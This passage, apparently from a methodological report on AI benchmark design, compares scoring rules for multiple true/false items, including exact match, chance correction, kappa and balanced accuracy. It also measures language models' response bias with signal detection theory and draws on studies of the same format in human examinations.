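| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 41% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |

Under exact match, a model that is right about nine statements in ten looks mediocre on sets of four and poor on sets of ten. Exact match also makes steady progress look sudden. Cutting the error rate per statement from 10% to 5% raises the score on ten-statement sets from 35% to 60%. Benchmarks with different numbers of options are also hard to compare, because a lower score on the longer sets may reflect only their length.

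Real errors tend to cluster within items, which softens the effect. The Göttingen students judged 86% of statements correctly. If their errors had been independent, they would have answered 47% of five-statement items and 41% of six-statement items perfectly, but they answered 51% of the two types combined perfectly. Some items were easy throughout, and others caused several errors at once.

SATA-BENCH shows how exact match can hide differences between incomplete answers. Llama 3.1 70B gave the complete list of correct options for 17.94% of the questions, and people without expert knowledge did so for 17.93%. On Jaccard, which credits incomplete lists, the model scored 56% and the people 45%, so the model's incomplete answers were considerably closer to correct.

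The amount of knowledge a score represents also depends on the scoring rule. If a test-taker knows half of all statements, spread randomly across sets of four, and flips a coin for the rest, each verdict has a 0.75 probability of being right. The expected score is 75% under per-statement accuracy, 53% under the half-point rule and 32% under exact match. None of these matches the 50% of statements the test-taker knows, and a reader given only the score can't tell which rule produced it.

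### Correcting for chance

The usual correction rescales a score so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect performance earns 1. If *s* is the score and *c* is the chance floor, the corrected score is

(*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

This reverses the formula *p* + (1 − *p*)/6 for the six-option version of SimpleQA. The hard part is choosing *c*. Suppose a model gets 70% of its four-statement sets entirely right. Its corrected score is 68% with the coin-flip floor of 1/16 and 60% with the whole-set floor of 1/4. When the model sees all four statements together and exactly one is true, 1/4 is the right choice. Using 1/16 would credit the model with knowledge for results it could get by noticing that each set has one true statement and guessing which one.

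For single verdicts, the standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which Harris and colleagues applied to their reviewers. It uses the same formula, where *s* is the share of verdicts that agree with the key and the floor *c* is the agreement expected if the model assigned its "true" and "false" verdicts at random, in the proportions it actually used. For "All False" on sets of four options with one true, *s* and *c* are both 0.75, so kappa is 0.

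With ten statements the correction can separate models that look identical. In this invented example, both models have a per-statement accuracy of 90%.

| | Marks everything false | Judges nine in ten correctly, true or false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-statement accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Exact match, if errors are independent | 0% | 35% |

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as graders of other models' answers and measured how much raw agreement overstates their performance. On JudgeBench, a set of paired answers with objectively correct labels, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the labels 66% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88.

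On another benchmark, MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every model. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, whereas 85% agreement on an evenly balanced two-way choice would give a kappa of about 0.70. The raw figure left out comparisons that people had called a tie, and kappa apparently included them. Both figures should therefore be computed on the same cases before one is subtracted from the other.

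Kappa also depends on the proportion of true statements, so its values are hard to compare between benchmarks with different proportions. Balanced accuracy is easier to interpret. A test-taker who ignores what the statements mean has the same probability *p* of saying "true" to a true statement as to a false one. The expected share of true statements marked true is then *p*, the expected share of false statements marked false is 1 − *p*, and their average, the expected balanced accuracy, is always one half. Coin flips, "All False", "All True" and a random whole-set guess therefore all have an expected score of 50%, however long the set is.

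### Whether the rule changes which model wins

The choice of scoring rule would matter little for comparing models if every rule ranked them the same way. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested whether the rankings change, using 31 models and 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. The models answered under ordinary multiple-choice scoring and under six schemes from educational testing. Each scheme changes the instructions as well as the points, and the prompts explained how the answers would be scored.

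In elimination scoring, the scheme closest to per-option verification, the model lists every option it thinks is wrong, which amounts to marking those options false. The score is the share of distractors on the list, or 0 if the correct option is on it too. "All False" therefore scores 0, but cautious guessing still does surprisingly well. A guesser who eliminates half the options at random scores 33% on average with four options and 28% with ten, more than one who picks a single answer at random.

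A second version closes that gap. With *n* options, the model gains 1/(*n* − 1) for each distractor it eliminates and loses a full point for eliminating the correct answer. Every blind strategy then averages zero. On a one-true set, this score equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. In the atmosphere example, "One extra True" eliminates two of three distractors and scores 2/3, which matches 2 × 0.83 − 1. An evaluator can therefore calculate the score from existing true/false verdicts.

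The study compared the models' order under each scheme with their order under ordinary scoring. It used a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. As a control, it also reworded the ordinary instructions without changing the scoring. These are the results for ARC:

| Change from ordinary scoring | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence-based marking (a high stated confidence raises both the reward and the penalty) | 0.95 |
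| Negative marking (the model may abstain and loses points for a wrong pick) | 0.94 |
| Reworded instructions only | 0.93 |
| A probability for every option | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct (fewer points for each extra attempt) | 0.86 |
| Elimination, with or without the penalty | 0.80 |

Negative marking changed the models' ranking no more than new wording did. The penalty for a wrong pick among *n* options is 1/(*n* − 1), so a model that never abstains scores exactly its chance-corrected accuracy. Applying the same correction to every score can't change the ranking. Only abstentions can, and most of the models rarely abstained on ARC or MMLU. They abstained more often on SuperGPQA, which is much harder.

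Elimination scoring changed some models' rankings substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first on ARC under ordinary scoring but came 18th under elimination, and on MMLU it fell from 5th to 11th. GPT-5 stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks under both scoring schemes, so the best model overall didn't depend on the scheme.

Ranks on ARC exaggerate the differences because the benchmark is nearly solved. Under ordinary scoring, 21 of the 31 models were within 2.5 percentage points of each other, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. Under elimination, the same 21 models ranged from 84% to 98%. Asking models about the wrong options evidently exposes weaknesses that asking them to pick the right one doesn't, even on school science questions. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole shift, since the control condition was subject to the same crowding and still reached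 0.93.

Failures to follow the instructions are harder to rule out. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.5% on ARC when picking an answer and 14.2% under elimination, well below what random elimination would score. *Check The Scoreboard* interprets this as reluctance to eliminate options. But the same model scored exactly 0 when it had to give a probability for every option, which suggests that it sometimes failed to return a usable answer. Rewording the instructions also raised Llama 3.1 405B's MMLU score from 69% to 79%.

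A cleaner test is to score the same answers under different rules, as Xu and colleagues do in SATA-BENCH. OpenAI's o3 leads GPT-4.1 on exact match, 41.8% to 40.5%, but GPT-4.1 leads on Jaccard, 75.2% to 73.9%. Both margins are small.

The reversal is much larger for precision, the share of a model's chosen options that are correct. Llama 3.1 70B ties for the highest precision of all 27 models, at 89.6%, because it selects few options and is usually right about those. A rule that never penalizes omissions would put it at the top, even though its exact-match score is less than half of o3's.

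### Which scores to report together

Exact match is the best headline figure for one-true sets, because it corresponds to answering the original question correctly and answering "All False" scores zero. The evaluator should report it with its chance floor, calculated for the way the statements were presented to the model. If the sets differ in length, the evaluator should report each length separately or average the floors over the sets.

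A report should give balanced accuracy alongside exact match, preferably with the two rates it averages. For example: "Exact match 68% (chance floor 25%), true statements marked true 81%, false statements marked false 93%." Balanced accuracy is then 87%, and exact match corrected for chance is 57%. These figures show that the model knows a good deal about single statements but rejects true ones (19%) more often than it accepts false ones (7%). Per-statement accuracy, about 90% here, would not show any of this on its own.

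Evaluators who also publish per-statement accuracy or a half-point score can make it interpretable by reporting what "All False" and "All True" would score on the same test. These baselines are trivial to calculate. If a model scores 91% and "All False" scores 90%, readers can see without a formula that the model barely beats answering "false" every time.

A thousand questions with ten statements each produce 10,000 verdicts, but verdicts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Treating them as independent makes the margin of error too small. Resampling whole questions avoids this.

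Evaluators should fix the scoring rule before they see the results, because the choice of rule can decide which of two close models scores higher. They should also fix in advance any cut-off for turning probabilities into verdicts. For seven of their smaller models, Xu and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best Jaccard score on 100 held-out questions. A different cut-off might have given those models better exact-match scores, so their low exact-match scores partly reflect the decision to tune for Jaccard.

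## Do models lean towards "true" or "false"?

A model may mark both nitrogen and oxygen true because it doesn't know which gas dominates the air, or because it calls statements true on little evidence. Exact match doesn't separate these causes, but they can be distinguished using two error rates, how often the model marks false statements true and how often it marks true statements false. Psychologists combine such rates using signal detection theory, and several recent studies have applied it to language models.

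### A cut-off for saying "true"

Suppose the model has some degree of belief in each statement and answers "true" whenever that belief exceeds a fixed cut-off. Its beliefs in true statements are higher on average than its beliefs in false ones, but the two ranges overlap. Better knowledge reduces the overlap, while response bias depends only on the cut-off.

The hit rate *H* is the share of true statements that the model marks true. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of false statements that it marks true. If the beliefs in each group follow bell curves of equal width, these two rates give both quantities, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out:

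*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the two groups' average beliefs, and *c* is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. The model leans towards "true" when *c* is negative and towards "false" when it is positive.

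In this invented example, two models are equally good at telling true statements from false ones and differ only in their cut-offs for answering "true". All beliefs are independent, and each set has one true statement.

| | Lenient model | Strict model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 3 | 3 |
| Cut-off *c* | −1 | +1 |
| Hit rate | 99.4% | 69.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 84% |
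| Exact match, four statements | 33% | 68% |
| Exact match, ten statements | 4% | 65% |
| Ordinary multiple choice, four options | 96% | 96% |

The lenient model accepts the right option 99.4% of the time, but it also has to reject three wrong ones, and it rejects each only 69.1% of the time. Its exact-match score is therefore 0.994 × 0.691³, or 33%. The strict model tends to reject the right option instead, an error it can make only once per set.

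The last row is the same for both because picking one option doesn't involve the cut-off, so accuracy depends only on *d′*. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses this relation in reverse to calculate *d′* from models' accuracy on 2,000 four-option trivia questions.

A model can do worse on true/false verdicts than on multiple choice even if it has no lean. Multiple choice only requires it to rate the right option above the others on the same question, while getting every verdict right requires one fixed cut-off to fall between the right option and its closest rival on every question. Even with the best possible cut-off, these two models would get only 79% of the four-statement sets entirely right.

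### Too many "true" marks after conversion?

Liu and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions with ReVeL, then measured the share of each model's wrong answers in which it marked more than one statement true. The share was 72% for GPT-5, 80% for GPT-4.1 and 86% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest share of the seven models, at 63%. Liu and colleagues conclude that models lean towards "true" once they no longer compare the options.

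These are shares of the wrong answers only. If a model got 70 out of 100 sets right and marked extra statements true in 24 of the other 30, its share would be 80%, although it made this error in only 24% of all sets.

A model with no lean would also produce a high share. When one statement in a set of four is true, a model has three chances to accept a false statement and only one to reject the true one, so most random errors add a "true". The table gives the share a model would get on Liu and colleagues' measure if it were equally accurate on true and false statements and its errors were independent.

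| Accuracy on each statement | Sets of four | Sets of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 72% | 88% |
| 95% | 73% | 88% |

It is unclear which column applies. Liu and colleagues call the dataset MMMU-Pro, which has ten options per question, but their main experiments use the older MMMU, which usually has four. They also list Llama 3.3 70B among their models, although it can't read images and both datasets consist of questions about images. If the sets had ten statements, all seven models marked extra statements true less often than unbiased errors would predict. If they had four, GPT-5 exactly matches a model with no lean, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B is about 14 points above that level.

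The statements shared a prompt, although Liu and colleagues describe the models as judging them "in isolation". A model could therefore avoid this fault by marking only the likeliest statement true, but most of the models' wrong answers didn't follow that pattern.

### Picking the right option while accepting others

Better evidence of a lean towards "true" comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. They took knowledge questions from MMLU and a medical benchmark, kept those that a model answered correctly in every possible order of the options, and turned each option into a separate yes-or-no question. A model that chose the right answer so reliably might be expected to reject the other options.

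It often didn't. These are the results on MMLU without worked examples. The last two columns apply the formulas above to the published rates.

| Model | Right options accepted | Wrong options rejected | *d′* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 1.7 | −1.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 2.3 | −0.5 |

Llama 3 70B and ChatGPT-3.5 resemble the invented pair, since their sensitivity is similar but their cut-offs differ. If errors were independent, Llama would judge all four options correctly on about 7% of questions and ChatGPT-3.5 on about 28%, even though both had answered all the original questions correctly. The comparison is rough, because the filtering may have left the two models with different questions, and real errors cluster. But *c* is negative for all seven models tested on MMLU, so the lean towards "true"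 isn't limited to this pair.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model choosing among options picks the least incorrect one and may treat several as acceptable. To test this, they took questions the models had got wrong and asked the models to select every correct option. GPT-4o's selections on MMLU included the right option 90% of the time and the wrong option it had originally picked 91% of the time. In many of these cases, the model had evidently ranked another option above the right answer without ruling the right answer out.

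They also found that the models' confidence in the most tempting wrong options was 84% to 99% as high as their confidence in the right ones. This comparison is less persuasive because, for the wrong options, it counts only cases where the model accepted them.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested much newer ones by pooling the answers to several questions, removing some of the right answers and allowing the model to decline a question. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of false answers on every benchmark, but it still answered 17% of the unanswerable questions on QuALITY (a reading test), 31% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on a medical benchmark with images. The Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of them. The models may have been settling for the least wrong answer, but they may also have been reluctant to decline, and the test didn't collect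 true/false verdicts.

### Select-all questions: too few answers

In *SATA-BENCH*, most models ticked too few boxes when a question had several right answers, which is evidence against a general tendency to accept too much.

Xu and colleagues built the benchmark from 1,604 questions in six areas, including law, biomedicine, news and toxic comment detection. Each question has between 3 and 16 options, and an average of 3.55 are correct. In the final review, three people checked every question. The researchers told the models in the instructions that at least two options were correct.

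Even o3, which had the best exact-match score at 41.8%, selected 0.39 too few options per question on average, and Llama 3.1 70B selected 1.12 too few. The shortfall grew with the number of correct options. Xu and colleagues suspect that models select too few because they have been trained and tested on questions with a single answer.

Models select too few options on *SATA-BENCH*, which is stronger evidence of a lean than the ReVeL figures. Each question has more wrong options than right ones, so without a lean towards "false", models' errors would make them select too many.

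Not every model tended to select too few options. GPT-4.1 selected only 0.04 too few on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku selected 0.18 too many. But GPT-4.1 chose the right number on only 46% of questions, so its surpluses and shortfalls were cancelling out in the average.

*TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, also found that some newer open-weight models lean towards "true" and others towards "false". Its 2,386 questions with several right answers have 3.50 correct options on average. Qwen3.5-2B chose an average of 1.84 options and Gemma-3-12B chose 3.82. Qwen2.5-14B chose 3.40, close to the correct number, and mostly erred by choosing a slightly wrong set.

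Xu and colleagues tested the effect of stating the number of correct options in the prompt. They also told the same three models to examine the options one by one. The table gives the averages.

| Instructions | Exact match | Options selected, compared with the correct number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 33.0% | 0.25 too few |
| Examine the options one by one | 30.5% | 0.64 too few |
| State the exact number of correct options | 54.0% | 0.08 too few |

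Telling the models to examine the options one by one changed the score little and made the shortfall worse. The instruction only addressed how they should think, since they still saw the whole list and still answered with a list.

### One model, two leans

Xu and colleagues also asked about each option in a separate yes-or-no question, using seven smaller models whose probabilities they could read. This took 15,517 calls, compared with 1,650 when they gave the model each question once and selected every option whose letter had a probability above a cut-off.

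| Model and method | Correct options selected (recall) | Selected options that were correct (precision) | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi3-7B, whole list | 35.7% | 87.3% | 3.0% |
| Phi3-7B, separate yes/no | 72.4% | 78.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whole list | 45.8% | 72.2% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, separate yes/no | 89.5% | 40.3% | 0.12% |

When each option was asked as a separate question, six of the seven models found more of the correct options, but the selections of all seven became less precise. This was a large improvement for Phi3. The DeepSeek model went from missing most of the correct options to accepting nearly every option. Since a question has about 9.4 options on average, selecting all of them would give a precision of about 38%, barely below the model's 40.3%. It got about two questions entirely right.

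Some of the DeepSeek model's apparent lean could come from how Xu and colleagues read its answers. They used first-token probabilities, which are unreliable for a model that normally reasons before answering.

Several things could explain why the format changes a model's lean towards "true" or "false". In a list, the model rejects an option just by not selecting it, and the strongest options draw probability away from the others. When the model judges each option separately, the options don't compete, and a distractor can seem true because it is written to sound plausible. The shift may have nothing to do with what the model knows about the subject.

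Even changing the order of two possible replies can move the cut-off. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. The base version of OLMo 2, which had not been trained as an assistant, answered "AI" for 89% of the messages when the options were named in one order and for none when the order was reversed. Across all the models, changing the order mainly moved the cut-off and affected sensitivity less.

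Models do not always favour agreement. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on classification questions about legal documents, posing each question both as a neutral choice between two labels and as a yes-or-no question about one of them. In English, every model said "yes" to the proposed label less often than it chose that label in the neutral version. GPT-4o chose it 2,129 times out of 3,394 but said "yes" to it only 1,249 times. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

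The answers to the "Do you disagree…?" questions don't support Braun's interpretation of this as a lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. Answering "no" to these questions endorses the proposed label, so GPT-4o should have said "no" about 2,129 times to match its choices in the neutral version, but it did so only 1,476 times. Braun compares the 1,476 with the 1,265 times it had chosen the *other* label, which makes "no" look unusually common. Compared with how often they had chosen the proposed label, all five models said "no" too rarely. The English results look more like a reluctance to endorse the proposed label, or a preference for the first-named label in the neutral version.

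### Balancing the statements

If nearly all the statements in a test are true, a model that always says "true" looks knowledgeable. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* when they generated statements from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. They made false versions by replacing one part of a fact at random, such as changing Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Chicago. They then collected each model's answers to 2,000 true and 2,000 false statements.

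Balancing true and false statements stops the test from favouring one direction, though it doesn't move a model's cut-off. If two statements in every set of four were true, the lenient and strict models in the invented example would each get 47% of the sets entirely right, instead of 33% and 68%. A model with the same knowledge and a neutral cut-off would get 76%. A lean still lowers the score, as it should if the test is meant to measure verdicts, but the drop is the same in both directions.

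The false statements also need to be as tempting as real distractors. A random replacement may produce an absurd claim that any model rejects, which lowers the false-alarm rate without showing that the model can tell close options apart.

Allowing "I don't know" adds another cut-off, and models differ greatly in how often they give that answer. In the DBpedia test, Llama 2 13B gave it for 104 of the 4,000 statements and Llama 2 70B for 3,536. Models can therefore differ in how often they answer true or false at all, as well as in how much they lean towards "true".

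### Pairing each statement with its negation

An evaluator can remove a lean by asking separately about a statement and its negation, which can also expose contradictions. If the model's evidence for the statement is *s* and its lean adds *b* to every answer, the two results are *s* + *b* and −*s* + *b*. Half the difference is *s*, so the lean cancels out. An evaluator without access to probabilities can still count the pairs in which the model judged both statements true, or both false.

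This works only if the model takes account of the "not". Laubrock tested negated statements about which country a city is in. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, with *c* at 2.6 and 3.0. Their sensitivity (*d′*) was also poor, at 0.80 and −0.88. The negative *d′* means that Apertus tended to rank false negated statements above true ones. A lean can't cause this, because moving the cut-off doesn't change the ranking.

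Yet a simple classifier trained on either model's internal activity could separate true from false perfectly. Another classifier, trained only on statements without a negation, got the negated ones backwards, apparently because it had learned to detect whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Training the models on example conversations raised the sensitivity of their answers to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test could measure. The base version of Qwen3 8B had no such problem.

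Comparing a model's verdicts on a statement and its negation can help identify the cause. A model with a strong lean towards "true" accepts both, whatever the topic. A model that overlooks negation accepts both if the plain statement is true and rejects both if it is false.

### Fitting the cut-off on other questions

When token probabilities are available, an evaluator can choose a better cut-off than the model's own. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how much this can matter. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

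The model always scored "YES" above "NO", but the gap was larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones in 89% of possible valid-invalid pairs. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single new cut-off for this gap on 29 of the test's 30 logical structures and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81%.

They got the same result without an answer key by setting the cut-off so that half the answers were "YES". If each set has four statements and only one is true, someone could similarly choose a cut-off that marks a quarter of all statements across the benchmark true. This corrects the lean using only the overall share of true statements, and doesn't force exactly one "true" in each set.

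A cut-off fitted for one prompt can fail with another. When Villuri and colleagues applied a cut-off fitted on one wording to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the wordings produced similar leans, but only 63% to 75% if the leans were far apart. Evaluators therefore have to refit the cut-off for each model and prompt, using questions that don't count towards the score.

Changing the cut-off can't fix every failure. When the labels were arbitrary letters, with "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, one order of the options made Qwen3-4B rank the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. With "YES" and "NO" as labels, the same model was already 93% accurate and gained nothing from a fitted cut-off. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether frontier models need a fitted cut-off.

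Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect when probabilities aren't available. Four examples brought the smallest model's average score difference almost exactly to the cut-off and raised its accuracy to about 82%. The ranking of the conclusions changed much less than the cut-off did, so the examples seem to have corrected the model's lean more than they improved its logic.

### Saying how many statements are true

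A model that is told exactly how many statements are true doesn't need a cut-off, since it can mark that many of its strongest candidates true. When only one statement is true, though, this brings back ordinary multiple choice, so the number is more useful as a diagnostic. Running a sample with and without the number shows how much it helps the model.

*Choice Funnel*, Xu and colleagues' own method, is designed to find when to stop selecting answers without being given how many options are correct. The model picks the likeliest option, then the program removes it from the list and asks again. After the first pick, the program adds "none of the above" to the list, and the process ends if the model chooses it. A probability limit can end the process earlier. On all seven smaller models, this method beat separate yes-or-no questions, with exact-match scores of 14% to 29%, and needed less than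 half as many calls. It is better suited to select-all questions than to true/false verdicts, because the model always chooses at least one option and compares the options with one another.

Stating only the overall share of true statements reveals less, but models may not use it sensibly. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, and an ideal judge's odds would shift by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the base models moved only 6% to 51% as far as they should have. After training as assistants, five of the six models moved too far, by 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount. For Gemma 3 4B, naming the human share first instead of the AI share roughly halved the shift. Telling a model that a quarter of the statements are true may therefore replace one lean with another.

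## What have human examinations shown about sets of true/false statements?

Students also lean towards answering "true". The psychologist Lee Cronbach reported this in 1941, when he compared students who marked every option true or false with students who marked only the true ones. Multiple true-false items have been used ever since, and research on them covers several problems that evaluators of language models have encountered more recently.

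### From schoolrooms to medical examinations

An ordinary true/false test consists of unrelated statements, and a guesser has a 50% chance of getting each one right. According to *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, this is why licensing bodies such as the NBME removed true/false questions from their question banks. *Advances in Item Design*, a survey of question formats, notes that true/false questions have a bad reputation but lists the multiple true-false item among the revisions worth using.

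Medical schools outside the United States kept the format. *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams* covers 32 end-of-term examinations that three Swiss schools held in 2016. On average, 31% of the items were sets of four true/false statements, and in one examination more than half were. Kanzow and colleagues list other names for the Kprim format, including "cluster true-false" and "Type X".

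In the 1990s, Kansas used a format similar to true/false sets in its state reading and mathematics tests. Children had to mark the correct options and leave the others blank. Pomplun and Omar's *Multiple-Mark Items* (1997) found that over 95% of children followed the directions and fewer than 1% skipped these items.

University biology teachers adopted the format to detect students who hold correct and incorrect ideas at the same time. A student may know that mutations arise at random and also believe that organisms under stress can produce the particular mutations they need. A multiple-choice question lets that student choose only one of these ideas, so several recent diagnostic tests for biology courses ask students to judge each statement true or false.

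### The same biology questions in both formats

The clearest comparison is in *Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format* (Couch, Hubbard and Brassil, 2018), which used four examinations in an introductory biology course. The examinations included 36 questions in total that each had one right and three wrong options. Each examination had two versions, and a question that was multiple choice in one version was a set of four true/false statements with the same wording in the other. The 194 students in the analysis therefore answered about half of these questions in each format. The groups taking the two versions did almost equally well on the questions that were identical in both.

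On average, 67% of students picked the right option in multiple choice, but only 36% judged all four statements correctly. For a question about how enzymes speed up reactions, the figures were 95% and 49%.

| Option | Picked in multiple choice | Marked true in the set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right option | 67% | 81% |
| Most popular distractor | 20% | 39% |
| Second distractor | 9% | 31% |
| Third distractor | 4% | 23% |

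The last row matters most to a teacher, because hardly anyone picked the third distractor, yet nearly a quarter of the students thought it was true. Multiple choice also underestimated how many students accepted the right option, since some who accepted it chose a distractor they liked better.

Couch and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the students who pick the right option probably misjudge at least one of the others. They infer this by comparing two groups, since no student answered the same question both ways. Some of the gap between the groups also comes from slips, because judging four options gives students more chances to make one. If the errors had been independent, the rates in the table would give 0.81 × 0.61 × 0.69 × 0.77, or 26% of sets entirely right. The actual figure was 36%, because some questions were easier throughout and some students knew the whole topic.

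Sets of true/false statements looked easier than multiple choice when each statement was scored separately, with an average score of 72% compared with 67%. The score for one question rose from 48% in multiple choice to 63% as a set, while the score for another fell from 93% to 83%. Weaker students gained the most. Much of this is probably because students are more likely to guess correctly on a single true/false statement, which narrows the range of scores.

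The pattern didn't depend on the stakes. A year later, Couch and colleagues asked two sections of the course 16 new questions during lectures. Students in one section picked one option on a handheld device, and students in the other typed the letters of all the statements they thought were true. Multiple choice again underestimated how many students would accept each option, by similar proportions.

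The options in these questions didn't exclude one another, so a student could consistently believe two of them. This limits what the study implies for converted benchmarks. Couch and colleagues advise keeping multiple choice when one answer rules out the rest, as when students calculate what proportion of offspring will have a certain genotype. By that advice, the atmosphere question should stay multiple choice. Someone who knows that nitrogen makes up most of the air can reject the other three gases without knowing anything about them, so the extra verdicts add little.

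### How students get from beliefs to answers

Brassil and Couch (2019), in *Multiple-true-false questions reveal more thoroughly the complexity of student thinking*, used the same data to build a statistical model that explains the answers in both formats at once. It allows for three states of knowledge:

- Mastery means that the student judges all four options correctly.
- Partial mastery means that the student knows the right option but also believes the most tempting distractor.
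- Informed reasoning means that the student is sure of nothing and goes by how plausible each option seems.

For students in the last group, each option has an "attractiveness", the probability that such a student would mark it true. Suppose the right option has an attractiveness of 0.6 and the distractors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The student judges all four statements correctly with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 17%. In multiple choice, the student must pick one option, so the calculation includes only the four patterns with exactly one "true" and divides the probability of the correct pattern by the sum of all four. That gives 47%, almost three times the probability for the set of statements.

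This rule turns a language model's separate probabilities for the options into a choice among them, and it discards how believable each option seems on its own. Brassil and Couch could closely predict the multiple-choice results from the true/false answers alone, but because of this loss they couldn't use the multiple-choice answers to predict how many students would accept each statement. More tempting distractors would reduce the number of students who pick correctly without mastery, but in Brassil and Couch's statistical model many still did so even when every distractor was as attractive as the right option.

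Brassil and Couch found that random guessing played almost no part in how test-takers answered. Replacing informed reasoning with random guessing worsened their model's fit more than any other change they tried, and adding random guessing to the full model brought no real improvement. Cronbach had reached the same view decades earlier, writing that "No guess is a completely random response". The chance floors that evaluators calculate are therefore useful as baselines, but they don't accurately describe what an uncertain test-taker does.

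Brassil and Couch also report that the share of fully correct sets almost equals the share of students with mastery, whereas the multiple-choice score greatly overestimates it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they inferred mastery from the answers themselves, and their model requires every student with mastery to get the whole set right. Couch and colleagues cite a more convincing outside check, an interview study in which students' spoken explanations matched the ideas revealed by their true/false answers. They also cite their own earlier work, in which students rarely volunteered wrong ideas in written answers. Misconceptions can therefore stay hidden in free answers as well as in multiple choice.

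### How much the extra verdicts are worth

Examiners judge a test partly by its reliability, meaning how consistently it would rank the same people if they took another version. They usually estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when a test has more parts or when scores on its parts are more strongly correlated. Splitting each question into four true/false judgments gives the test four times as many parts, so alpha should rise.

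A student's verdicts under one stem are linked not only by general ability but also by a shared topic, a shared passage and perhaps the same misreading of the question. A student who has revised enzymes gets all four statements right, and one who missed that lecture gets several wrong. This agreement raises alpha and so makes the test look precise, although it reflects what the student knows about enzymes, not biology as a whole.

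To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that verdicts on different questions have a correlation of 0.05 and verdicts under the same stem have a correlation of 0.25.

| Test | Alpha over single verdicts | Alpha over whole questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 unrelated statements | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 80 unrelated statements | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 80 statements in 20 sets of four | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The sets help, since 0.72 is well above the 0.51 for 20 single statements. But they measure less precisely than 80 unrelated statements would, even though alpha calculated over single verdicts is higher for the sets. Calculating alpha over the 20 set totals avoids this misleading increase.

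Pomplun and Omar found some dependence of this kind in the Kansas tests and recommended scoring each item as a whole. Poorly written sets increase the dependence. Kanzow and colleagues checked 18 multiple true-false items from dental examinations for cues, including statements that exclude or imply one another. Half of the items had at least one cue. Students judged 91% of the statements correctly in the items with cues and 84% in the others.

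One employment test for IT staff shows answer options one at a time, and candidates must respond to each before seeing the next. *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items* analyses the answers of 648 candidates to 83 such items, all adapted from ordinary multiple choice. This format is the nearest human counterpart to presenting each option to a language model separately, although candidates can remember earlier options, unlike a model given a fresh prompt for each one.

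### Precision per question and per minute

Two older studies, Frisbie and Sweeney's *The relative merits of multiple true-false achievement tests* (1982) and Kreiter and Frisbie's *Effectiveness of multiple true-false items* (1989), compared the formats directly. According to Brassil and Couch, these studies and the biology experiment found higher alphas for the true/false sets, even after allowing for the number of items and the time they take. Couch and colleagues draw on the two older studies to estimate that students judge about 2.6 to 3.4 statements in the time they need for one multiple-choice question with four or five options. A set of four statements therefore takes roughly 20% to 50% longer than an ordinary question.

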